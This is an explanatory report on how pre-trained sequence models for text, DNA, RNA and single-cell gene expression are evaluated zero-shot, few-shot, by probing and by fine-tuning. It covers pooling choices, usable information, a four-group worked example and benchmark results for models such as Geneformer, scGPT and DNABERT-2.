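# Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned evaluation of pre-trained sequence models

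## Pre-trained sequence models, their embeddings and the ways to test them

Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells, scored well in their developers' papers after further training on labelled data. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested both models without that further training in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* and found that they mostly separated cell types worse than simple methods did.

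Pre-trained sequence models are neural networks that now exist for text, DNA, proteins, gene expression and time series. Such a model takes a string of elements, called tokens, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and those around it. In pre-training, developers train the model on a large body of unlabelled data without a particular task in mind. Other people can then test what the vectors are useful for with no labelled examples, with a handful, or with many thousands and further training of the model's weights. These tests can give different results.

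### How pre-training works

Pre-training needs no human annotators because the data already contain the answers. The developer hides part of a sequence, the model assigns probabilities to the possible missing elements, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the true element more probable. Two versions of this method, masked prediction and next-element prediction, dominate in genomics, according to *Transformer models in genomics* (Farooq, Atito and colleagues, 2026). Language researchers use the same two.

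BERT, a text model from Google, learned by masked prediction. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides. (They put a mask symbol in place of only four in five of these, because the symbol never turns up when people later use the model. The rest became a random token or stayed as they were.) Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give a small worked case, the sentence "The early bird catches the worm" with "early" and "worm" hidden. Training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

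log Pr(early | visible words) + log Pr(worm | visible words)

Using natural logarithms, a model that gave the two words probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5 would score about −2.08, and a model that gave both words a probability of 1 would score 0.

In next-element prediction, the model sees only the elements before the one it is predicting. For a sequence x₁, …, xₙ, training maximises the sum of log Pr(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ) over the positions i, so the model learns to predict "bird" from "The early" and "catches" from "The early bird". OpenAI used this objective to train GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

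Researchers used the same two objectives for data other than text, but changed the tokens. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces a DNA model whose tokens are single nucleotides (A, C, G or T) and which was trained on 9 trillion base pairs to predict the next one. ESM-2, a protein model, predicts masked amino acids. Gene expression is harder to turn into a sequence, since a cell's profile is a set of activity levels, one per gene, with no natural order. Geneformer lists the genes from most to least active, relative to the rest of the cell, and predicts masked genes in the list. scGPT sorts the activity values into 50 bins and predicts the bin of a masked gene. A time-series model might take hourly electricity demand, with single readings or short stretches of them as tokens, and predict the next hours from past ones. Its pre-training task is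 forecasting, which is already what most users want. Predicting masked genes is rarely useful in itself, and it is less obvious that a model that can do it will also sort cells by type.

The pre-training objective affects what the vectors contain. In a left-to-right model, a token's vector contains no information about the tokens after it. Devlin and colleagues trained such a model on the same data as a masked one and fine-tuned both. On SQuAD, where the system must mark the answer to a question in a passage, the left-to-right model reached an F1 of 77.8 and the masked model 87.9 (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and superfluous words). On the sentiment of film reviews, their scores differed by only half a point. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, with 38 models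 of 210 million to 1 billion parameters and over 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs. Masked models again generally gave better text representations, but next-token models learned more from limited data and were more stable in fine-tuning.

### Reading out an embedding

Each layer of a network produces one vector per token, h₁, …, hₙ. Most tasks concern the whole sequence, such as deciding whether a stretch of DNA is a promoter, so the evaluator has to choose a layer and a way of merging its token vectors into a single vector, the embedding of the sequence.

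Embeddings are usually taken from a model's final layer, but an intermediate layer often works better. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares all layers of three language models on MTEB, a suite of text-embedding tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. The gain can be much smaller. *ESM2-Guided Context-Aware Annotation Completion Supplements Carbohydrate Metabolism Coverage in Silage Microbial Metagenomes* uses ESM-2 to annotate microbial genes, and reports an F1 of 0.851 with averaged vectors from layer 25 and 0.846 with those from layer 33, the last.

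Merging the token vectors is called pooling. The commonest form is the mean,

e(x) = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n,

and max pooling instead keeps the largest value in each coordinate. BERT and its descendants put an extra summary token at the front of every sequence, and one can take its vector alone. With a next-element model people often take the last token, the only one whose vector can draw on the entire sequence.

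*Benchmarking DNA foundation models for genomic and genetic tasks* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared mean, max and summary-token pooling for five DNA models on 52 two-class datasets. The main score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly drawn positive example above a randomly drawn negative one. Mean pooling beat both alternatives by a statistically significant margin on 35 to 42 of the datasets, depending on the model. Compared with summary-token pooling, it raised AUROC by an average of 1.4% for GROVER and 8.7% for HyenaDNA. It also narrowed the range of the models' average AUROCs, from 0.708–0.799 with the summary token to 0.795–0.822. Ranking the five models by their summary-token scores would therefore have measured, in good part, how well each model's summary token works.

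Devlin and colleagues had warned in a footnote that BERT's summary vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned, because pre-training used it only to judge whether one sentence followed another. But averaging the token vectors does not always work better. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) compares embeddings from DNABERT-2, one of the same five models, with a simple description of each sequence by its six-letter strings. The summary token beat this description on 19 of 54 datasets, while the mean beat it on only 12. Averaging still seems a sensible default, but it is more careful to tune both the layer and the pooling method. In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible*, Datta, Shatabda and Rahman (2026) chose the pooling and the classifier on a held-out 10% of the training data and used the test set only once, at the end.

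### Attaching a task head

A task head turns the embedding into a label or a number. The full predictor is g(f(x)), where x is the input, f is the pre-trained model together with its pooling, and g is the head.

For classification with BERT, g is a single matrix with one row per class. Multiplying it by the embedding gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes and the smaller BERT's 768-number embeddings, g adds 1,536 weights to the 110 million in f. Other heads are bigger. Feng and colleagues used a random forest, and Datta and colleagues tried several heads, including a small neural network with layers of 512 and 256 units. For *DART-Eval*, a benchmark for DNA models, Patel, Singhal and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network on the token vectors of the last layer. A head can also have no weights to train, such as a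 clustering algorithm or a rule that compares two embeddings by distance.

### The ladder of regimes

An evaluation regime specifies which parts of g(f(x)) may be changed using the task's labels, and how many labels are available. The table lists the regimes from least to most adaptation.

| Regime | Weights of f that change | What becomes of g | Task labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | A fixed rule: a distance, a clustering, the model's own probabilities, or its answer to an instruction | None |
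| Few-shot | Usually none | Examples in the prompt steer the answer, or a small classifier learns from them | A handful, typically 1 to 10 per class |
| Probing | None | Trained | Usually a whole training set |
| Partial or LoRA fine-tuning | Some layers, or small added matrices only | Trained | Usually a whole training set |
| Full fine-tuning | All | Trained | Usually a whole training set, often thousands of examples or more |

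A zero-shot test need not use embeddings. Patel and colleagues gave each DNA model a real regulatory element, a stretch of DNA that helps switch genes on or off, and a shuffled copy of it. They counted the model as correct if it assigned the real element the higher likelihood. Zero-shot testing of a language model usually means giving it only an instruction.

Few-shot testing of language models took its present form with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues put worked examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and changed no weights. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt. The few-shot category is slightly awkward because it is defined by the number of labels, while probing and fine-tuning are defined by which weights are trained. A classifier trained on frozen embeddings with five examples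 per class is therefore both a probe and a few-shot test. This report calls any test with so few labels "few-shot", whatever the evaluator trains.

Probing takes little compute because f stays frozen, so one pass over the data yields embeddings that any number of heads can reuse. Fine-tuning changes f, so the embeddings must be recomputed during training. In partial fine-tuning, the evaluator unfreezes a few layers or uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then uses W + BA, up to a scaling factor, and only B and A are trained. For a 768-by-768 matrix and a rank of 16, the setting Datta and colleagues chose, that means training 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824, about 4%. They used the same data split, pooling and head design for their frozen and LoRA-tuned DNABERT-2, to isolate the effect of training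 f. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Devlin and colleagues did this with BERT on tasks with 2,500 to 392,000 training examples.

Scores mostly rise from zero-shot evaluation to probing to fine-tuning, but the gains vary widely. On a task of finding names in news text, a frozen BERT with a trained recurrent network on top came within 0.3 points of the fully fine-tuned model (F1 of 96.1 against 96.4). Patel and colleagues measured how often each DNA model scored the real regulatory element above its shuffled copy. For the Nucleotide Transformer the share was 0.745 zero-shot, 0.917 with a probe and 0.976 with LoRA. For Caduceus it was 0.971, 0.896 and 0.971. The Caduceus probe probably did worse than the zero-shot test because it had only the last layer's vectors to work with, while the zero-shot test used probabilities computed by the full model. A small network trained from scratch reached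 0.932, higher than either probe. A stricter way to isolate the effect of pre-training is to compare each model with the same architecture with random weights.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Kedzierska and colleagues use "zero-shot" for embeddings that are analysed without further training for the task. They clustered cells by their embeddings and checked the clusters against known cell types. Feng and colleagues also write of "zero-shot embeddings", but they train a random forest on labelled sequences and score its predictions, which is probing in the ladder's terms. *BarcodeMAE+* (2026), on a model for the short DNA stretches that identify species, also applies "zero-shot" to a comparison of frozen embeddings that includes nearest-neighbour classification, in which a sequence takes its genus from the most similar labelled examples. This method needs labels to make a prediction, even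 though it changes no weights. *BarcodeBERT*, on a model for the same kind of data, instead lists nearest-neighbour classification as a form of probing.

The ambiguity arises because some people count labels and others count updates to f. Brown and colleagues had already called "zero-shot transfer" potentially ambiguous in 2020, since people used it for models that received no weight updates but did get examples in the prompt.

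From here on, zero-shot means using no task training, and no task labels except to compute the score. Probing means applying a trained or label-dependent classifier to a frozen embedding, even where a source calls this zero-shot. The line is still a little blurred. For example, Kedzierska and colleagues ran their clustering at 20 levels of coarseness and kept the one that agreed best with the known cell types, so they used labels to choose one setting.

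### The scores

Accuracy is the share of examples that the predictor labels correctly. It flatters on lopsided data: if 90 of 100 sequences are negative, answering "negative" every time scores 0.9. AUROC would give that predictor 0.5, its value for guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between predicted and true labels. For two classes, with TP and TN the true positives and negatives and FP and FN the false ones, it is

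MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)].

It runs from −1 through 0, the level of chance, to 1, and by convention the always-negative predictor gets 0.

Two scores measure how well embeddings group items. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares a clustering with known labels. It counts how often the two agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, then rescales the result so that random groupings average 0 and identical ones score 1. Silhouette width needs no clustering algorithm if labels already define the groups. For each item, it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the mean distance to the item's own group and b is the mean distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, but Kedzierska and colleagues rescale it to between 0 and 1, so 0.5 means overlapping groups.

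Kendall's tau compares two rankings, such as those of the same models on two benchmarks. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, so if the benchmarks order one pair differently, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

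## Matching the test to the claim, and why one embedding can pass one test and fail another

How good a pre-trained model is depends on what it will be used for. A biologist with a new set of unlabelled cells cannot use a method that needs labels, while a company with 100,000 labelled documents has little reason to care how the embeddings cluster. An evaluator should therefore write down the claim first, then choose a regime in which it could prove false. The table lists such regimes for five common claims.

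| Claim | Regime that tests it | Baseline it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The embeddings are usable where no labels exist | Zero-shot | Simple features or the field's standard label-free method, scored by the same rule | The baseline scores as well or better |
| The embeddings hold information that a simple classifier can extract | Probing | Chance, and the same classifier on the raw input | The probe stays at chance (if it beats chance but not the raw input, the model has not made the information easier to extract) |
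| The model saves labels | Few-shot, repeated with several numbers of labels | The same classifier on the raw input, or a network trained from scratch, with the same labelled examples | The baseline reaches the target score with as few labels |
| The model gives the best final performance | Fine-tuning on all available labels | The strongest alternatives, pre-trained or not | An alternative scores higher |
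| Pre-training helped | Whichever regime the help is supposed to appear in | A random-weight control | The control scores as well |

The random-weight control is an untrained copy of the model. All baselines should get the same data splits, labels, tuning effort and scoring as the pre-trained model.

The claims are fairly independent. A model can give the best final performance because its architecture suits the task, even if pre-training contributed nothing. Pre-training can also help a model that still isn't worth using. Kedzierska and colleagues found something close to the second case with scGPT. Its pre-trained versions typically clustered cells better than a version with random weights, but simpler methods mostly did better still.

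The name of a test does not always indicate which claim it supports. *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (2026) reports "zero-shot annotation" of cell types by comparison with labelled cells. This is probing, and it does not show whether the embeddings are usable without labels.

### Usable information

Suppose someone intercepts an enemy's encrypted messages. Measured by Shannon's mutual information, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. They are useless to anyone else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use this case in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* to argue for a measure that takes the observer's computing limits into account.

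Mutual information is also an awkward measure for embeddings. No processing of an input can raise its mutual information with a label, so by this measure a raw DNA sequence is always at least as good as any embedding of it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that if every distinct sentence is assigned a different whole number, those numbers have the same mutual information with any property of the sentences as BERT's representations do, even though they would be a poor input for a classifier.

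Xu and colleagues instead begin with a set V of allowed predictors. A predictor q takes an input x and gives a probability to each possible label y. It can also receive an empty input, written ∅, in which case it can only guess from the overall frequencies of the labels. The uncertainty that remains about the label Y, with and without the input X, is

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ q(Y|X)]

H_V(Y|∅) = inf E[−log₂ q(Y|∅)]

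where E is the average over the data and inf is the lowest value that predictors in V can reach or approach. Usable information is the difference between the two:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

In a task with two equally common labels, the best predictor without access to the input gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its log loss is 1 bit per example. If the best predictor in V uses the input to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, the loss falls to about 0.15 bits, and the input contains about 0.85 bits of usable information.

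Xu and colleagues also require that the predictors in V be able to ignore the input. This guarantees that I_V is never negative, and it is zero if the input and the label are independent. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, I_V is the R² of linear regression multiplied by the variance of Y. Processing the input can increase I_V but not mutual information. For example, decrypting a message increases I_V for a human reader, and a good embedding increases it for a linear classifier.

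An evaluation regime fixes V, the set of allowed predictors. With a linear probe, V contains the predictors g(f(x)) in which g is linear and f is the frozen model. With full fine-tuning, f can vary as well, so V contains all the probe's predictors and many more. Zero-shot clustering fits the framework only loosely, since clustering scores don't use probabilities, but one can think of V as the predictors whose only input is a cluster number. Changing the regime therefore changes the quantity being measured, so it makes little sense to treat a zero-shot score as a quick estimate of a fine-tuned one.

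Enlarging the predictor family V can never raise H_V(Y|X). *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) adds that the task is at least as easy for the larger family, provided both families can model the label frequencies. In theory, fine-tuning therefore cannot do worse than a linear probe on the same model, but in practice it can, because H_V(Y|X) is defined by the best predictor in V, and training on limited data may not find it.

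Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate I_V by fine-tuning a model twice, once normally and once with an empty string in place of every input. They compare the log-probabilities that the two versions give to the correct labels of held-out examples. On SNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, this estimate ranked four language models in the same order as accuracy did, but it was more sensitive to overfitting. After ten passes through the training data, the estimate was at its lowest for all four models, while accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak. The models had begun to assign lower probabilities to the correct labels well before they started to misclassify the examples. Xu and colleagues derive a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound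 takes about four times as many examples. The bound is looser for more complex families, which is one practical argument for simple probes.

### Four groups of points

A small example shows how the same embedding can give very different results under different evaluation regimes. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates and the samples form four equal groups, exactly at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate depends on the batch (which of two laboratories processed the sample), and the second is the label the user wants to know.

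Without labels, the user might run k-means, which divides the points into clusters to minimise their squared distances from the cluster centres. If the two clusters follow the batch, the centres are at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and every point is at a squared distance of 1 from its centre. If they follow the label, the centres are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the squared distance is 100. So k-means splits the points by batch. Each cluster contains both labels in equal numbers, and the adjusted Rand index with the label is about 0. The silhouette width, which ranges from −1 to 1, is also higher for the batch (about 0.95) than for the label (about 0.10).

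Now suppose the user has one labelled example of each class, drawn at random, and gives every other point the label of the nearer example. Half the time the two examples come from the same batch, say (10, 1) and (10, −1). The point (−10, 1) is then 20 away from the correct example and about 20.1 from the wrong one, and the classifier labels every point correctly. The other half of the time the examples come from different batches, say (10, 1) and (−10, −1). The point (10, −1) is then 2 away from the wrong example and 20 from the correct one. Every point gets the label of the example from its own batch, which is correct for 50% of them. The average accuracy is 75%, but each run scores either 100% or 50%, so a user who tries only one pair of examples will conclude that the embedding is either perfect or worthless.

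A linear probe with plenty of labels scores 100%, because it can give the first coordinate a weight of zero. The embedding has 1 bit of usable information about the label for linear predictors, and 0 bits for predictors that see only the k-means cluster.

Much of this is due to scale. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation moves the groups to (±1, ±1). Splitting by batch and splitting by label are then equally good under the k-means objective, and the nearest-example classifier averages 87.5% if ties are broken at random. The linear probe still scores 100%.

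Real embeddings can be just as lopsided. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined four language models with 768-coordinate vectors and found that one to five coordinates often dominated both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed over 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, removing one coordinate produced similarities that explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. Yet the coordinates that dominated the similarities were not the ones that mattered most for the models' predictions. Standardising each coordinate brought the similarities closer to human judgements of which words are alike, so a test based only on the unadjusted distances would have underrated these embeddings.

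If the raw input already contained the example's two coordinates, a linear classifier on the raw input would also score 100%, and pre-training would have added nothing. Suppose the raw input were two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label depended on whether their signs agreed. No straight line separates the classes, and the best linear predictor extracts 0 bits about the label. A model that multiplied the two numbers would raise this to 1 bit, which would be a contribution even though the mutual information with the label stayed the same.

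The single-cell literature has a case closer to the first situation. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) trained the same kind of classifier on embeddings and on conventionally processed gene expression. On one large set of human cell types, the mean F1 was 0.911 with TranscriptFormer embeddings and 0.887 with the processed expression. The classifier did nearly as well without the embeddings, so most of the 0.911 is weak evidence about pre-training.

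Subtracting the baseline's score from the embedding's score can mislead in the other direction if the two contain different parts of the answer. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Such cases are fairly rare, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the identity of the word, and the representation would look useless. They propose conditional probing, which trains one probe on the baseline B together with the embedding f(X), and another on B alone:

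conditional score = score of [B, f(X)] − score of [B, 0].

In tests for part of speech on ELMo, an older text model, the first contextual layer scored 0.20 bits above the input layer and the second scored 0.16 bits above it. The conditional scores, which measure what each layer adds to the input layer, were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the apparent loss between the two contextual layers was therefore information that the input layer already had.

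### How many labels the test supplies

The definition of usable information does not account for how many labelled examples it takes to find a good predictor. In the four-group example, a linear classifier can predict the labels perfectly, but two examples may not be enough to reveal which coordinate matters. To test whether a model reduces the number of labelled examples needed, the evaluator needs to vary how many are provided.

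Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's loss against the number of labelled examples it was trained on. If L(n) is the expected loss after n examples, the number of labels needed to reach a chosen loss ε is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. They tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with three inputs to the probe: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on small photographs, and the compressed code from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, here the digits.

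| Input to the probe | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder's code | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |
| Photograph network's layer | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |

With 60 labels the autoencoder was the best choice and the pixels were the worst, but with 31,936 labels the autoencoder was the worst. The photograph network reached the target with roughly a ninth of the labels that the pixels needed. That kind of result would support a claim that an embedding saves labels. The losses with 60 labels were all poor, so choosing an embedding from them would have been premature for anyone who expected to collect more data.

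The same kind of reversal occurs between large image models. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, studied 169 of them on ImageNet. With all the labels, a linear probe had an accuracy of 76% on a version of SwAV and 74% on a version of MSN. With three labels per class, SwAV fell to 37% and MSN only to 63%. Dubois and colleagues separate the probe's error on its own training data from the extra error on new examples. SwAV had less of the first and more of the second. A single probing score would show only one model's advantage.

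### Two limits on inference

An embedding can fail a zero-shot test and still contain the information needed to pass it. In the four-group example, k-means misses the label entirely, but a linear probe finds it without error. People do conclude from zero-shot failures that the information is missing, though they usually hedge. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) tests four models of internet traffic on two labelled datasets and reports negative silhouette widths in seven of the eight cases. It suggests that the frozen embeddings "might not provide enough information" for the tasks. It also suggests that the embeddings may group the traffic by patterns other than the labels. Both explanations fit the scores equally well, and a probe could help to decide between them.

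Even a failure after training is weaker evidence than it looks. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) includes a rare cell type with only three training examples. The classifier attached to a fine-tuned Geneformer had an F1 of 0.000 on it with all six of the loss functions tried. A separate linear probe on the same fine-tuned embeddings reached 0.175. That is still a bad classifier, but the embeddings clearly contained something that the original one had failed to use. (For a cell type that was easier to learn, Geneformer's own classifier did slightly better than the probe, 0.860 against 0.844.)

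Information can also be lost, for example when pooling gives two different sequences the same vector, but a finite test can seldom establish this. A failed probe supports only the narrower claim that this family of classifiers could not extract the label with this many examples. Similarly, if a language model fails a task when given only an instruction, this supports only the claim that it could not do the task from that instruction alone.

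Success after fine-tuning also doesn't show that pre-training supplied the information. The labels may have supplied it during fine-tuning, or the raw input may have made the task easy already. When an evaluator fine-tunes every weight, a pre-trained network and a random one of the same architecture have the same set V, because training can in principle move either to any setting of the weights. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, their scores would be equal. Pre-training can therefore help under full fine-tuning only because real training has too few labels, too little time, or an optimiser that gets stuck. These limits are often severe, so the benefit can be large, but measuring it requires comparing the fine-tuned score with that of the random-weight control.

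A probe has a milder version of the same problem, because a flexible probe with enough labels can learn the task by itself. Whitney and colleagues cite earlier language research in which evaluators had to restrict the probe's capacity or the amount of labelled data before they could distinguish pre-trained representations from random ones.

### Which regime should count

Researchers who work on single-cell models disagree about which of these tests matters most. Kedzierska and colleagues argue for zero-shot evaluation because much single-cell work is exploratory, and the biologist does not yet know which cell types are in the sample. There are therefore no labels to tune on, and nobody can train a model to recognise a new cell type before someone has found it. Alex Lu, a co-author, calls this "a bit of a chicken and egg problem" in a conversation with Huizinga on the podcast *Abstracts*.

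Lu also argues that a large network may do well after fine-tuning simply because it is large, whether or not it learned anything from pre-training on millions of cells. In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of foundation models in single-cell biology*, Rosenfield, Lu and colleagues cite their earlier work on protein models, where bigger models sometimes captured information relevant to a task by chance. Lu says that if a model learned biology in pre-training, that knowledge should be present in its embeddings before fine-tuning.

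The argument from exploratory work seems right for that use. The second argument is correct about fine-tuning but shows less about zero-shot tests than Lu suggests. Clustering detects only the information that dominates the distances between embeddings, so it can miss other knowledge they contain, such as the label in the four-group example. A probe with a random-weight control is a fairer test of whether the model learned anything from pre-training.

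The developers of many models, however, meant users to fine-tune them. In *About silico perturbation*, a discussion on Geneformer's download page, the developers write that fine-tuning on relevant data will generally improve predictions. Geneformer's *Getting Started* page strongly recommends tuning the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of frozen layers, for each application. A zero-shot score gives little guidance to a user who has labels and follows this advice. *BMFM-RNA* (2025), which introduces another gene-expression model, treats the two regimes as complementary, with zero-shot tests measuring the quality of the representation and fine-tuning measuring its adaptability. In its experiments, fine-tuning raised the average F1 for cell types by 0.028 to 0.039 over a linear classifier on frozen embeddings. The paper also warns that most published fine-tuning results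 are hard to reproduce, because the same dataset can give very different scores depending on preprocessing and data splits. This is a practical reason to use frozen tests, though these choices can affect their scores too.

Much of the dispute disappears when each result is compared with the claim it tests. The Geneformer discussion lists ten applications that the developers demonstrated with fine-tuning and six that they demonstrated zero-shot. Cell type annotation is among the ten, so poor zero-shot clustering does not contradict that result. However, on Geneformer's *About* page, the developers also claim consistent gains from zero-shot use and a "fundamental understanding of network dynamics" from pre-training. These claims are so broad that the developers can hardly object when others test the model without fine-tuning.

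Many biologists are in between, with no labels for their new sample but thousands of labelled cells from earlier studies. The closest test for them is to train a probe on the earlier studies and score it on a new one. The probe cannot identify a cell type absent from the earlier studies, so anyone hoping to discover new types would also need a zero-shot test.

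## Testing without task labels

A zero-shot test has no trained head, so the evaluator must supply a fixed rule, called the readout, that turns the model's output into an answer. The readout might be a distance between two embeddings, a ratio of two probabilities or the reply to a written question. Training a probe can compensate for an embedding that is hard to use directly, but a zero-shot readout is fixed, so the score always measures the model and the readout together.

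### Clustering and pairwise similarity

To test clustering, the evaluator embeds every item, runs a clustering algorithm on the embeddings, and uses the known classes only to score the result, usually with the adjusted Rand index. Most algorithms need a number of clusters or a similar setting. Keeping the setting that best matches the classes, as Kedzierska and colleagues did, makes the clustering depend on the labels. Fixing the setting beforehand, or choosing it by a criterion that needs no labels, such as the silhouette width of the clusters, avoids this. Single-cell models mostly did poorly in tests of this kind.

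Another approach compares pairs of sequences instead of clustering them. *A Comparative Review of RNA Language Models* (2025) takes 100,000 pairs of RNA sequences from the same family and 100,000 from different families, and tests how well the similarity of their embeddings separates the two groups. Two models, RNA-km and MP-RNA, did poorly, although they were among the best at predicting which parts of an RNA molecule pair up when it folds. *Zero-shot benchmarking of RNA language models in structural, functional, and evolutionary learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 RNA models with three readouts: attention weights (how strongly the model links one position to another) for folding, embeddings for classification, and sequence probabilities for the effects of mutations. It also finds clear trade-offs between the three, so a poor result with one readout is weak evidence of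 how a model will do with the others.

### The distance between an original and a mutated sequence

A variant is a sequence that differs from a reference sequence by a mutation. Geneticists want to know which variants are harmful, and they have reliable labels for few of them. In the simplest zero-shot test, the evaluator runs the reference and the variant through the model, takes an embedding from each, u and v, and computes the cosine distance

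d = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

This test assumes that a harmful mutation moves the embedding further than a harmless one does. AUROC measures how well that distance, d, ranks harmful mutations above harmless ones.

In *BEND*, Marin, Teufel and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 13 DNA models. They gave each model the 512 bases around the mutation and compared the vectors at the mutated position. On 105,263 variants, some of which alter gene expression, the AUROCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.60. On 295,495 variants, some of which cause disease, twelve models scored between 0.44 and 0.56, and a version of the Nucleotide Transformer trained on many species scored 0.77. Its lead came from variants in introns (the stretches a cell cuts out of a gene's transcript) and at the sites of the cuts.

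An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmful mutations tended to move the embedding less than harmless ones. The smaller HyenaDNA model scored 0.44 on the disease variants. Treating smaller movements as the sign of harm would have raised this to 0.56, but the evaluator would need labels to know to do that.

The embeddings did contain useful information. Marin and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on the frozen vectors for other tasks. With DNABERT-2's vectors, the network predicted DNA methylation (a chemical mark that helps to silence genes) with an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.84 for the same network on raw DNA. DNABERT-2 scored 0.49 and 0.51 in the two variant tests, but those are different tasks, so the methylation result doesn't prove that its embeddings encode the effects of variants.

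### What changes a distance

The same DNABERT-2 scored higher on BEND's variant tasks in *JEPA-DNA* (2026), with AUROCs of 0.543 for expression and 0.680 for disease. *JEPA-DNA* used the summary token's vector as the embedding instead of the vector at the mutated position, and may also have used a longer stretch of DNA. Nobody had retrained the model, so the rise of 0.17 on the disease variants must come from the test setup.

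Pooling matters because most mutations change one base in a sequence of hundreds. If a mutation changed only one of n token vectors, the mean would move only 1/n as far as that vector. This alone would do little harm, since AUROC depends only on the order of the distances. However, a mutation usually changes the neighbouring vectors slightly too, and hundreds of these small changes can outweigh the one at the mutated site. Using only the vector at that site avoids this problem, but in left-to-right models that vector contains no information about the bases that follow. HyenaDNA is a left-to-right model, which may partly explain its weak scores in BEND.

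Evaluators also have to choose which layer to take embeddings from. *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* uses layer 20 of the 24-layer Nucleotide Transformer and an internal layer of Evo 2.

Scale and a few dominant directions can distort cosine similarity as well as the Euclidean distances in the four-group example. The embeddings (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, so they look almost identical. If every embedding in the dataset has a first coordinate near 100, subtracting the average embedding leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. Timkey and van Schijndel found such dominant coordinates in real language models. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the vectors, so (1, 1) and (3, 3) are identical by cosine but 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard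 deviation needs no labels, so the test is still zero-shot if the evaluator chooses this step in advance and applies it to every model.

Some readouts have little justification. *NABench* (2025), a benchmark for DNA and RNA models, uses the mean of the coordinates of a variant's embedding vector as its zero-shot prediction of fitness. Nothing in pre-training makes this mean rise with fitness, so a low score on this test would be weak evidence against a model.

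### Changing the pre-training instead

*JEPA-DNA* tests whether different training can make the distances more informative. It continues the training of three DNA models with an added objective, so that they learn to predict the embedding of the complete sequence from a partly masked version, as well as the missing tokens. This raised DNABERT-2's cosine score on six of eight variant tasks, with the largest gain on the disease variants, from 0.680 to 0.762. Two controls continued with the original objective alone, one for the same number of steps and one for the same computing time. They scored 0.638 and 0.631, so extra training alone did not cause the gain.

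Even so, the results were mostly poor. Across the eight tasks, 22 of the three retrained models' 24 AUROCs were below 0.60, and the third version of the Nucleotide Transformer fell from 0.713 to 0.680 on the disease variants. The paper reports that "all evaluated models struggle" in this setting. Part of the improvement may come from a closer fit between training and test, because the new objective and the readout both compare whole-sequence embeddings by cosine similarity.

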